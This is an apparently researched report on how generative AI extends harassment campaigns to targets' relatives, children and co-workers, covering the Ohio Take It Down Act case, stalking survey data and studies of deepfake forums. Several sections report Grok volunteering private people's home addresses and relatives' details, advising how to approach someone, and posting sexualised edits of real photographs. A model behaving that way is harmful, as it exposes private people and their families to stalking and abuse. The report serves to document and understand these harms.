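# AI-assisted harassment of a target's relatives, children and associates, and the safeguards that reach them

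## Who are the bystanders in a harassment campaign, and how are they drawn in?

AI-assisted harassment is the use of generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, video or speech on request) to threaten, humiliate or pressure someone. The best-known form uses synthetic intimate images, which are sexualised pictures or videos of real people made or altered with AI without their consent.

The primary target of a campaign is the person the attacker mainly wants to hurt. Attackers often also go after the target's parents, partners, children, friends and co-workers, which this report calls collateral targeting. Anyone they reach this way is a bystander, whether the attacker chose them for their tie to the primary target or hit them by mistake. Many bystanders are private individuals, with no public profile, and some safeguards against AI fakes work only for well-known people.

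### The Ohio case

On 7 April 2026 James Strahler II, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing "digital forgeries", an offence under the 2025 US Take It Down Act. Prosecutors believe he is the first person convicted under that Act. According to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, Strahler harassed at least six adult women by phone, text and web posting between December 2024 and June 2025, and sent them nude images of themselves, some real and some AI-generated. His phone had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on it.

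He also involved many other people. He fabricated a sexual video of one woman with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He messaged the women's mothers, demanded nude photos, and threatened to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. He put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos, some of which showed the boys with their mothers or grandmothers.

According to court filings that Peter Beck reported on for the newsletter Court Watch, Strahler found the mothers' contact details and pictures online. He sent the first woman messages from unknown numbers while pretending to be a sympathetic friend, and offered to keep his phone on for her at all hours.

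Strahler's harassment continued after his first arrest. Police in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, questioned him soon after the first woman reported the messages, and he admitted sending them. He faced only misdemeanour charges, dated 5 January 2025, and soon went free, according to A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted*. A protection order barred him from contacting the woman, and the texts seemed to stop. Three months later, Beck writes, one of her co-workers began to receive the images, and she got calls that appeared to come from her bosses' numbers. The order covered only her, but police reportedly also warned Strahler to stay away from her family, friends and co-workers, and the messages still kept coming. Officers seized his phone in April and found that he was targeting other women. More women came forward in June, police arrested him again on 12 June,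 and federal charges followed on 23 June.

A federal court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, WHIO-TV reported. His devices held more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

Most of this is unusual in scale, but continuing after a court order is not. *Research on Partner Stalking* (Logan, 2010), a review of the field, reports that about 35% to 39% of stalkers continued after a protective order.

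### Five roles

The people around Strahler's primary targets had different roles. The father was a *depicted* bystander, because the video used his likeness and could harm his daughter at work even if he never heard of it. The co-workers were *recipients*, the audience the attacker wanted, though nobody had fabricated anything about them. The mothers were *pressured*, because Strahler made a demand of them and backed it with a threat.

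The mothers were also *located*, which is a separate role. An attacker locates a relative or colleague by finding out who they are, where they live or how to contact them. Strahler had to identify the women's mothers before he could text them, and he needed the bosses' phone numbers before he could imitate them. He also quoted the women's home addresses in his threats, and a threat against a home concerns everyone who lives there.

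One person can hold several roles at once. The mother of the first woman who went to the police received images and also appeared in fabricated ones. Distinguishing the roles is still useful because each leaves different evidence. A depicted bystander's face is in a file that a platform could in principle find. A recipient has a copy of the file. Someone under pressure may have only a text message and appear in no images, and a located bystander may have no evidence until the first message arrives.

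A fifth role, which does not occur in the Ohio case, is the *mistaken* bystander, whom the attacker confuses with the primary target or one of the target's relatives. This could be a stranger with the same name, a tenant who has moved into the target's old flat, or a person whose face resembles the one in a photograph. Such a person has no tie to the campaign and no reason to expect it. It is hard to say how often this happens because the stalking surveys described below have no category for it.

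### Two distinctions that people often merge

Whether someone is a primary target or a bystander depends on what the attacker is trying to do. This is independent of whether the person was well known before the attack, so a public figure or a private individual can be in either role, which gives four combinations. Discussions of deepfakes tend to blur this distinction by contrasting celebrities with ordinary people, as if fame also determined who the intended victim was.

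| | Public figure | Private individual |
|---|---|---|
| **Primary target** | A politician or singer in fabricated pornography | One of the women Strahler harassed |
| **Bystander** | A head of state's wife, where the attacker wants to hurt her husband | The father, mothers and co-workers in the Ohio case |

Two federal prosecutions in New York concern AI-generated pornography. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) reports that the complaint against one man alleges at least 240 albums featuring female politicians, musicians and singers. The other defendant, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published images of celebrities and of private women, including recent high school graduates. Beck reports that he allegedly produced about 113 albums depicting at least 50 women, and that one album altered graduation pictures from a school yearbook. Neither man has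 been shown to have had a personal grievance, so "target" may be the wrong word for people chosen to draw viewers. The Texas defendant's case is still useful because a safeguard built on a list of famous faces could have recognised the celebrities but would have missed the private women.

The public bystander is the hardest of the four to document. The nearest example comes from two websites that US authorities seized in June 2026. Officials said they carried manipulated images of politicians, athletes, entertainers and several countries' first ladies. A first lady is well known largely because of whom she married, and an attacker might well use her to humiliate her husband. But officials did not say that anyone had this purpose, and the images may have been aimed at the women themselves. A clearer case would be a television presenter whose unknown brother is being stalked. The presenter's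 fame might get fabricated images of the presenter removed quickly, but it would not help the brother, whom the attacker actually wants to hurt.

Prosecutors do not connect the Ohio boys or their mothers with any of the six women. The boys were primary targets if Strahler picked them for their own sake, but bystanders if he used their faces to degrade their mothers. The video looks the same in both cases. A content moderator or automated filter with only the file cannot determine the attacker's aim, so a rule that depends on that aim will be difficult to apply.

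If AI-assisted harassment resembles older stalking, most of the people at risk are probably private individuals. Innovations Report's *University of Leicester and Network for Surviving Stalking*, published ahead of a survey whose results were due in January 2005, quotes the psychologist Lorraine Sheridan as saying that "normal people, not celebrities, are the vast majority of stalking victims". She gave no percentage and was speaking of stalking in general, but her statement is still a reason not to judge a safeguard by how well it protects celebrities.

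### How often stalkers reached other people before generative AI

Collateral targeting is much older than generative AI. Research on stalking (roughly, repeated unwanted contact that causes fear or serious distress) provides the best measure of what was normal before these tools existed.

The broadest figures come from a national survey of US residents aged 16 or over, carried out in the second half of 2019 and reported to Congress by the Office on Violence Against Women (2022). It estimated that 3.4 million people were stalked in a year. About 955,000 of them, or 28%, said the stalker had harassed their friends or family for information or repeatedly asked them for it. The survey's own figure is 41.5%, but that is a share of the 2.3 million people who experienced "traditional" stalking, such as following or waiting outside a home, and questioning relatives is itself one of the behaviours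 that put a victim in that group. Neither percentage covers cases where the stalker threatened or attacked relatives without asking them anything.

An earlier survey, of some 65,000 US adults in 2006, did ask about threats. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, published the first results in 2009. About 1 in 6 stalking victims feared for the safety of a child or other family member. About 4 in 10 stalkers had threatened the victim or the victim's family, friends, co-workers or pets, but this figure does not separate threats against the victim from threats against the others. The agency later discovered that it had counted some spam and telemarketing as stalking. In its revision (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2012), it removed 37 of the 983 stalking cases in the sample and recalculated only the main tables. A correction that small is unlikely to have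 changed either proportion much.

For a breakdown by relationship the best source is British. Storey, Pina and Williams (2023), in *The Impact of Stalking and Its Predictors*, coded 258 cases that reached the UK's National Stalking Helpline in 2018. The stalker had contacted third parties in 104 of them, or 40.3%. In 91 cases (35.3%) the caller described an effect on somebody else:

| Who felt an effect | Cases | Share of 258 |
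|---|---|---|
| Children | 37 | 14.3% |
| Other family | 28 | 10.9% |
| Friends | 22 | 8.5% |
| Partner | 18 | 7.0% |
| Colleagues | 8 | 3.1% |
| Neighbours | 6 | 2.3% |

These numbers could be too high or too low. People who ring a helpline probably have worse stalkers than most victims do, which would push the shares up. But advisers recorded the effects that callers mentioned unprompted, and a frightened caller may not think to mention a colleague. The numbers may also include people who were affected without being attacked, such as a child who suffers from watching a parent's fear. Storey and colleagues found only one earlier study that reported any effect on other people. It recorded "partnership problems" in 22.3% of a sample of cyberstalking cases and did not define the term.

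Logan's review covers people who stalk a current or former partner, the group that Strahler's case most resembles. One study in it compared women whose violent partners stalked them with women whose violent partners did not. Friends and family of the stalked women were 4.5 times as likely to have suffered threats, harassment or assault. Both groups of women had already lived with violence, and the review gives no underlying percentages, so the ratio is weak evidence of how common such attacks are overall. Logan adds that victims' new partners may also be at risk, and that people who stalk a current or former partner are more likely than other stalkers to assault third parties.

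In the British data, by contrast, callers with a more distant stalker, such as a stranger, reported somewhat more effects on other people than callers whose stalker was an ex-partner. The relationship was weak. Together, the stalker's closeness to the caller and the variety of the stalker's behaviour explained about 5% of the variation in these effects. The earlier finding also concerns only assault, while this one covers any effect on other people. Neither finding supports the assumption that only former partners target a victim's family.

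### Why attackers go through other people

The most obvious reason to involve bystanders is to get information. A stalker who has lost track of someone asks the people likely to know where they are, which is what the 2019 survey counted. In the few studies Logan found on the question, other people helped to track the victim in about half of partner-stalking cases or slightly more. They included friends, relatives, private investigators and the stalker's new partner. These helpers may not realise that they are doing part of the attacker's work.

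Leverage is more deliberate, because the attacker threatens a person the target cares about, or threatens the target in front of that person, and asks for something in return. Strahler did this with the mothers. Children give the attacker the most leverage, and Logan describes them as possible "tools, targets or allies" in stalking. Among women with protective orders who shared children with a violent partner, those whose partner stalked them were 8.4 times as likely to face threats to harm the children or interfere with their care. Stalkers can also use official channels. In six of the British helpline cases, social services investigated the victim after the stalker made a false accusation.

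Attackers also isolate their targets. Some friends will drift away if the friendship brings them abusive messages at work, and the target may withdraw to spare the rest. Isolation came up in 53 of the 258 British cases, about one in five. Whether stalkers plan this is less certain, because the evidence comes almost entirely from victims, who can report that they lost touch with people but have to guess at the stalker's intention.

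Harassers may also involve bystanders to punish the target, even when they demand nothing. A fabricated video sent to a colleague humiliates the target in front of someone she has to see at work. Women in Logan's review reported that stalkers harassed or lied to their co-workers. Hurting a bystander can also be a way to hurt the target directly. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Symptoms in Secondary Stalked Children*, a Danish pilot study, cites earlier research in which stalked mothers described feeling intensely powerless as they watched their children's reactions.

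Surveys are a poor way to distinguish these motives. In the 2006 US questionnaire, the question about whether the stalker had attacked a child, relative, friend or co-worker already included a motive, "in order to frighten or intimidate you".

Any claim that generative AI has made collateral targeting worse has to start from these figures. Stalkers were already contacting or questioning other people in roughly 28% to 40% of cases, depending on the sample and the question, so a campaign that reaches a victim's mother is not in itself evidence of a new problem. A rise in that share would be evidence, as would a change in what attackers do to the people they reach. The older research has a gap on the second point, because neither the helpline's categories nor the US surveys had an item for sexual images of a victim's relatives, and only five of the 258 British callers in 2018 reported "revenge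 porn". It therefore provides a usable baseline for stalkers questioning, contacting or threatening bystanders, but not for their using a relative's likeness in a fabricated video.

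## What do generative tools change for an attacker?

Long before generative AI, a stalker could buy an address, doctor a photograph or ring a relative with a false story. Each took time, money or skill, which gave some protection to people on the edge of a campaign, such as the target's cousin or colleague. Generative tools mostly reduce that effort, but they have almost completely removed two obstacles, the need for many photographs and the difficulty of getting an image to an audience.

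### Finding people

The clearest test of whether a chatbot will help an attacker locate someone is Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, published by the technology site Futurism in December 2025. Futurism gave the free web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses in very short requests. Ten queries immediately produced the person's correct, current home address. Seven produced a real but outdated address, four produced a correct workplace, and about a dozen produced somebody else's details. Grok flatly refused only once.

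The details Grok added without being asked matter more for bystanders. They often included phone numbers, email addresses and accurate lists of the person's relatives, with the relatives' addresses. One answer named several of the person's children. Someone who knows only the primary target's name could locate a whole family with one question. Harrison Dupré doesn't count the answers that listed relatives, so it is unclear how typical this was. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests.

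Grok got these addresses from existing sources. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that Futurism's screenshots credited at least some of them to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. People-search brokers copy public records, link them to a named person and sell the result for a few dollars or even cents, rarely with a serious check on the buyer. A name and an approximate age are often enough to find someone through a broker, whereas getting a paper record generally requires knowing roughly where the person lives, visiting a government building and asking for it. Sherman writes that violent people have used these services for decades to stalk, assault and even murder.

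Brokers therefore did the most to make people easier to find, and they did so before chatbots existed. Harrison Dupré describes their sites as crowded and hard to parse, and says that Grok was remarkably efficient at searching them and checking the results against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. This saves a determined stalker some tedious work, but it probably matters more to one who would otherwise have given up, and to anyone looking for several relatives at once. Futurism did not run the same 33 names through a search engine or a broker's own site, so its test cannot show how much easier Grok made the search.

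Unlike people-search sites, chatbots can also give advice. In a follow-up the same week, Harrison Dupré reported that Grok would suggest how to find and physically approach a person. The New York Times' *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025) describes a lawyer in Minneapolis who said Grok had given an anonymous user detailed instructions for breaking into his house and assaulting him. The same article covers a wave of threats against women at Collective Shout, an Australian activist group. Some of the harassers claimed, perhaps only to frighten the women, that they had used Grok to work out how to find them at home and in local cafés.

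Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Futurism's test, so it is unclear whether Grok still behaves this way. Sherman tried four other chatbots in January 2026 but relied on Futurism's results for Grok. The only later evidence is a February 2026 report, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, which says Grok publicly gave an adult performer's legal name and birthdate without anyone asking for them. Accounts impersonating the performer reportedly appeared afterwards. The incident did not involve a home address, but it is a reason to doubt that xAI had solved the wider problem by then.

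### Finding the wrong people

About 19 of Futurism's 33 Grok queries led to an old address or to somebody else's details, nearly twice as many as led to a current home address. These errors protect the person the attacker is looking for, but they can lead the attacker to harass someone else by mistake. Grok also often listed people with similar names and their supposed addresses, and prompted the user to narrow the search.

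Outdated records and shared names caused confusion before AI too. But people-search sites typically make the user choose between several profiles under the same name, so the user can see that the match is uncertain. A chatbot can make that choice for the user and present the answer with unwarranted confidence. Harrison Dupré noticed this "authoritative ease" in Grok's replies. Futurism did not follow up on the wrong results, so its test measures search errors, not how often harassers go to the wrong address.

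Image tools create a similar risk when people use them to "unmask" a stranger whose face is covered or blurred. The photograph does not show the hidden features, so the software generates plausible ones. The resulting face may resemble someone with no connection to the event, and a crowd searching for a culprit could blame that person. There is no reliable count of how often this happens.

### Depicting people from a single photograph

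Until recently, an attacker who wanted convincing AI pictures of a particular person usually needed a collection of photographs of them. The attacker would take an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, and train it further on the photographs until it could reproduce the person's face. A version of this technique that needs less computing power trains only a small add-on file and leaves the original model unchanged. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that this version took as few as 20 images, about 15 minutes and a graphics card that fits in a consumer computer. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people.

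*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied synthetic intimate images that users of an anonymous forum requested and exchanged in early 2026. It argues that celebrities used to be the most accessible targets because many clear photographs of them were easy to find, and concludes that attackers can now work from one picture. An attacker could therefore make such images of a target's mother, even though there may not be twenty clear photographs of her online.

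The newer tools start from an existing photograph of the face, so they do not have to learn it from many examples. They either alter part of that photograph or use it as the reference frame for a short video.

In the forum data, fame had less to do with the choice of model when the attacker needed only one photograph. Cui and colleagues used automated detectors to estimate which model had made each item. Among fully synthetic still images, one model for which people had shared many celebrity add-ons accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. In video, where one starting picture is enough, the leading model made 61.0% of the celebrity clips and 70.7% of the rest. These figures are approximate, since the software that separated celebrities from other people was right on 88 of the 100 images checked.

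The fall from 20 photographs to one is an inexact comparison, because 20 pictures can train a reusable generator that places someone in any number of new scenes, while a single picture supports edits or animations of that picture. Doctoring one photograph is also much older than AI, but doing it with image-editing software took skill. Cui and colleagues cite commercial services that charge as little as six US cents an image and ask the user only to upload a photograph.

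Having few pictures online is therefore no longer much protection, and private individuals relied on it more than anyone else. The usual advice to be careful about what one posts also helps less, because a relative with no social media account may still appear on an employer's staff page or in someone else's wedding album. One of the Collective Shout campaigners found that some of the violent videos showed her in a blue floral dress she owned. She had worn it in a photograph an Australian newspaper published a few years earlier.

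### Staging threats and emergencies

The best-documented threat video that involved a target's children probably did not use generative AI. In September 2023, a man posted a three-minute TikTok video in which an animated figure murders a woman representing Jennifer Johnson, a judge in Dixie County, Florida. Johnson later told a forum of women judges that he had named her and talked about her divorce, her remarriage, her children, and where she lived and worked. Her children saw the video on social media. She reported it immediately, but said law enforcement took five months to treat it seriously. A court convicted the man in November 2024 and gave him the maximum sentence of 15 years.

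The 19th's *‘Not a way to live’* (2025), which carries Johnson's account, calls this an AI video, but The New York Times reports that its maker most likely used a video game's character-customisation tool to create an avatar that looked and walked like the judge. The Times account is more specific and fits the footage, which The 19th also describes as imitating that game's style. If it is right, Johnson's case shows how far a determined person could already go without generative AI. The man spoke the details about her children, so they needed no image technology.

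AI has since made such threats easier to produce and more realistic. The Collective Shout campaigner received hundreds of harassing posts in 2025, including pictures and videos of her own violent death. The Times also found a YouTube channel with more than 40 realistic videos of women being shot, which experts thought were probably AI-generated. AI death threats that depict relatives may well exist, but these cases are not evidence of them, because The Times does not describe any that showed a target's partner, parents or children.

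The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who text someone, claim to have kidnapped a relative, and demand a ransom. They take a photo of the relative from social media or another public site, alter it, and send it as proof that they are holding the person. Some use messages that disappear after a set time, which gives the family little chance to notice a missing tattoo or wrong body proportions. The FBI does not mention AI in this notice, so these cases can't all be counted as AI-assisted, although image generators are well suited to altering the photos.

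Cloned voices serve the same purpose. According to the Times, copying a voice once took hours of recordings and now takes less than a minute of audio. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, a research review by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a system that needed only three seconds, so a voicemail greeting could be enough. In a "distress scam", the caller uses a copy of a relative's voice to claim an emergency and asks for money immediately. Reported losses from these scams exceeded $5 million in 2025, according to FBI figures in SecureWorld's *FBI*. The calls used to target mainly grandparents, but the FBI says scammers now imitate a wider range of relatives and friends.

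The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Distress scams accounted for about $5 million, or roughly 0.6% of those losses. The real share could be higher, because some families will not have reported the call or realised that the voice was synthetic.

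Unlike stalkers, these scammers choose people who might pay, and they usually have no grudge against the family. But a harasser could use the same methods to frighten a target's parents without asking for anything. The relative whose face or voice the attacker copies becomes a depicted bystander and may learn of the copying only when a panicked parent calls.

Generative tools have also changed sexual extortion. An extortionist used to need a real intimate picture, which usually meant tricking or forcing the victim into sending one. By April 2023, the FBI was seeing more victims who reported fake pictures made from their ordinary posts or video calls. The FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, published that June, describes offenders who demanded money or real sexual images and threatened to send the fakes to the victim's family and friends. Extortionists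 made such threats before AI, but now they can target someone who has never taken an intimate picture. Strahler went further by pressuring relatives directly, making demands of his victims' mothers.

Other staged emergencies bring the police to a family's home. In swatting, someone makes a false emergency call so that armed officers rush to an address and confront whoever is there. Swatting is older than generative AI, but the Times reports that callers can now support a false report with cloned voices and manipulated images. It also describes AI videos of supposed home invasions that led residents in several parts of the United States to call the police. The National Association of Attorneys General has said that AI "significantly intensified the scale, precision and anonymity" of swatting, but the Times gives no figures for this.

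Most people cannot reliably detect such fakes by eye. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants identified AI-generated images correctly 62% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. A mother might do better with images of her son because she knows his face well, but she might do worse if she has only a few seconds to look and believes he is in danger.

### Publishing in one step

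*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four stages that an attacker used to go through to publish a synthetic intimate image: getting a suitable tool, supplying a picture of the target, generating the image in private, and distributing it somewhere else. Each stage took some effort. Making the image and publishing it were also separate steps, so the attacker might lose interest in between, or a platform might block the upload.

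On the social network X, Grok combines all four. A user replies publicly to somebody's photograph and asks for a change, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread. The tool is part of the site, and the source picture is often already there.

When a picture appears beneath a target's own post, the attacker also doesn't have to find an audience. Friends, relatives and colleagues may already be looking there, so the picture can reach them without the attacker knowing who they are. Strahler, by contrast, had to identify one woman's co-workers before he could send them a video.

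Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok produced synthetic intimate images when users explicitly asked for them. They collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model picked out likely cases and one researcher checked them. This left 1,526 conversations (3.05%), or 2.94% after excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

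X had already tried to stop this in January 2026, when it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers and announced technical restrictions on editing real people into revealing clothes. The 3% was measured after those changes. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable sample from before January, so the figure may be a large improvement or none at all.

Their data on users suggest that the merged process attracts both habitual and casual offenders. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active accounts produced about a fifth of the cases. But around 80% of the accounts appeared only once. Some of those people probably made other requests that the sample missed. Even so, one would expect this pattern if the process is easy enough to use on a whim.

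Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to a figure that Cui and colleagues cite from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. No equivalent count exists for the older, separate tools, so we cannot tell how many of these images people would have made anyway.

### Mocking the dead

Generative tools also let people make someone who has died appear to say and do things they never did. Mantzarlis (2026), in *‘Digital desecrations’*, found more than 20 AI videos on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that impersonated a woman within days of a US immigration officer killing her in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. In one, she appears to joke about how she died. Mantzarlis also found dozens of videos mocking other people who had died tragically, and reported 102 videos to TikTok, which deleted 41 and put AI labels on some of the rest. YouTube decided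 that the three videos reported to it broke none of its rules.

Tamara Kneese, who has written a book on death and digital technology, told Mantzarlis that trolls have long used social media to harass the families of well-known murder victims. According to Julie Carpenter, another researcher, the difference is that older mockery depicted the dead person, whereas an AI video imitates their face and voice and makes them appear to take part in the joke.

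A dead person cannot be frightened or pressured, so the family are the living people most likely to suffer. The makers may not intend this harm. Mantzarlis does not report that anyone sent the videos to the woman's relatives, and many of the makers may have wanted only to get attention or make a political point. A parent who comes across such a video is hurt either way, but calling the videos collateral targeting would assume a motive that nobody has shown.

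### Which changes are measured and which rest on single cases

The evidence is best for the publishing step, because Fontana and colleagues took a large sample and people checked the suspected cases. However, the rate they report covers only one chatbot on one site over five weeks.

Futurism's test also produced a rough rate, with correct home addresses for 10 of the 33 names. If the names had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 47%, but Futurism does not say that it chose them at random. Nearly all the evidence on wrong-person results comes from the same small test.

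It is well established that one photograph is now technically enough to generate images of someone, but no study cited here examines how many pictures attackers actually had of the people they depicted. The FBI's national figures for distress scams measure money lost to fraud, so they leave out anyone who was terrified but did not pay.

The rest of the evidence comes from individual cases: AI-made death threats, harassers who say they used a chatbot to find someone's home, and the effect of mocking videos on bereaved families. Some of these cases are themselves uncertain, such as the disputed Johnson video. None of the evidence shows whether stalkers now involve relatives and friends more often than they did in surveys from before generative AI.

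## How often are people with no public profile targeted?

In earlier counts of synthetic intimate images, most of the people shown were famous women. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* (Stephan, 2025) repeats a widely quoted 2023 estimate that 99% of pornographic deepfake videos targeted women, the vast majority of them prominent actresses and musicians. Researchers who have since looked elsewhere have found many more private individuals. Their figures vary with where they looked and whom they counted as a celebrity, and none of them counted bystanders.

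### A site that allowed only celebrities

Private individuals appeared even on a website that banned videos of them. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what was then the largest open site for sexual deepfakes, which held almost 43,000 videos in November 2023. The site's rules required celebrities to have more than 100,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, or 200,000 on TikTok. The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found 271 (14%) fell far below those thresholds. They could find no online presence for 29.

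The true share could be lower, because some people may have deleted their accounts after discovering the videos. But it is more likely higher, because the researchers checked only the half of depicted people who appeared most often, and private individuals are probably more common among those who appeared once.

The 271 also show that follower count is a crude measure of fame. Han and colleagues mention 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had little or no social media following, though being on television made them somewhat public. The newscasters appeared in more than 300 videos posted by two users.

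### An anonymous request board

Cui and colleagues counted 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos on one forum, and 55.8% of them showed people who were not celebrities. The share was 53.5% for images and 60.3% for videos. The researchers chose a forum with no rule about whom users could depict. People there typically post a photograph, ask for a sexual version of it, and wait for someone with the right software to reply. Between 27 January and 8 March 2026, the researchers collected 80,366 posts containing 49,874 media files. Automated filters identified 15,902 images as synthetic and sexual. The researchers counted all 8,203 videos without filtering them, because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

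Their definition of a celebrity is broad, covering actors, singers, politicians, athletes, and influencers with more than 10,000 followers on any one platform. They took that threshold from Hawkins and colleagues, who had found a model tagged "Celebrity" whose subject had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Under this rule, a teacher with a popular cookery account could count as a celebrity, which should make the share of non-celebrities smaller.

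The software may not have applied the rule that way. Cui and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each picture showed a celebrity. Because a single agent too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities, they had a second Gemini agent check each "celebrity" label before accepting it. Together, the two agents were right on 88 of 100 hand-labelled images. If that error rate held for all the items and every mistake ran in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as about 44% or as high as about 68%. A model is also unlikely to recognise someone with 12,000 followers from their face, so the 55.8% labelled as non-celebrities probably includes some minor influencers who should have counted as celebrities.

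Requests provide stronger evidence. The researchers identified 16,876 posts asking for an image or video, and 12,615 of them (74.75%) concerned non-celebrities. Even if the software wrongly classed 12% of all requests as non-celebrity, more than 60% would still have concerned non-celebrities.

Being unknown gave people little protection once somebody had posted their photograph. Face-matching software found a reply to 22% of the requests about non-celebrities and 25% of those about celebrities. Both figures are probably too low, because the software struggles with unclear faces. Some image makers accepted only non-celebrities, and some asked for the person's name and relationship to the requester. The 74.75% may therefore partly reflect which requests the makers would accept, as well as whom the requesters wanted to see.

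Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8% with a figure of 4.7% from earlier work, but the comparison is doubtful. The main earlier study of targets they discuss, by Han and colleagues, put the share of people far below the fame thresholds at 14%. It also reported that 95.3% of the people checked were women, which leaves exactly 4.7% who were not, so the lower figure may come from a misreading.

The two studies also measured different things. The 14% is a share of people, while the 55.8% is a share of images and videos. Someone with 50,000 followers would count as a celebrity in the newer study but fall below the older site's threshold. Private individuals make up more of the material on the request board. But one site banned such material and the other did not, so the difference doesn't measure change over time.

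Cui and colleagues suggest three reasons why private victims go unnoticed:

- **They are dispersed.** The ten most depicted celebrities account for 15.7% of all the celebrity items, which makes their cases conspicuous. Private individuals each appear in only a few items.
- **Their images travel less.** Images of one celebrity turned up in 38 threads, while an image of a private individual rarely left the thread where it first appeared. The person in it may never find out.
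- **They get less attention.** Journalists report attacks on celebrities, who also have more resources to respond. Other victims may stay silent to protect their privacy.

The researchers observed the first two patterns in their own data. They did not test the third, though it is plausible.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied another board on the same site and found almost the opposite. The researchers analysed the text of 282,154 posts from June to November 2025. Their software labelled 6,098 posts as requests targeting celebrities and 190 as requests targeting private individuals, or 3% of the two groups combined.

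This is probably partly because users of this board shared custom models, which are easiest to make for people with many photographs online. The researchers found such models for 141 female celebrities. Their method also makes private individuals hard to detect, because they did not look at pictures. Users can request images of a celebrity by name, but they have to upload a photograph to request images of a neighbour. Most of the 17,702 image requests the researchers identified had neither label.

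### Grok's public replies

Fontana and colleagues also counted the people depicted in their 1,526 confirmed cases. This gave 1,822 "target entries", one for each person in each conversation, so somebody who appeared in three conversations counts three times. An AI model then assigned each entry a public role:

| Role | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content creator | 458 | 25.1% |
| Celebrity | 436 | 23.9% |
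| Private individual | 414 | 22.7% |
| Other | 304 | 16.7% |
| Adult content creator | 113 | 6.2% |
| Politician | 97 | 5.3% |

The breakdown by role is much less reliable than the count of cases. Two people labelled 200 of the entries by hand and resolved their disagreements, and the model's choice of role matched theirs only 52% of the time. The two annotators had also often disagreed with each other at first (their agreement score was 0.441, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), mostly about whether someone was a private individual, a content creator or an adult performer. A photograph and a short X profile often do not show whether a person has an audience.

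Fontana and colleagues call the 22.7% conservative because some people in the other categories may be private individuals. But the model mostly confused private individuals, content creators and "other", which together hold 64.5% of the entries, so some of the 414 labelled as private individuals may have had a substantial following. The true share of private individuals could be well above or below 22.7%, and an overall accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which.

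These data begin after X had restricted the tool. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of about 3 million sexualised images covers an earlier 11-day period. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center applied that share to the full 4.6 million.

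With a sample this large, random error would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of a sexualised image, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, matters far more because it includes any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear. The Center did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so its total may include images of people whom Grok invented from a text description, people who were already wearing a bikini, and users who asked for pictures of themselves. The total is a good estimate of how much sexualised material Grok produced, but it does not show how many real people Grok depicted without their consent.

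For the same reason, the gap between the Center's 65% and the roughly 3% that Fontana and colleagues measured later is not evidence that abuse fell. The later study counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people.

Neither the Center's estimate nor the press analysis published alongside it gives a share for private individuals. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. They write that some of the women were popular influencers, musicians or actresses and others appeared to be everyday users of X, but they do not say how many were in each group.

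*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, comes closest to estimating the share of targets who have no public profile. An AI model recognised a public figure in only 6% of 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud concludes that the rest "probably" showed regular users or niche influencers. However, the sample included every kind of image, and only about half showed people in minimal clothing. The faces that the model did not recognise could also include local politicians or people who do not exist.

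### Why the shares differ

| Study | What the researchers counted | Who counted as not famous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Most-depicted people on a celebrity-only site | People far below 100,000 to 200,000 followers | 14% |
| Medeiros and colleagues | Requests whose text indicated the kind of target | People described as private | 3% |
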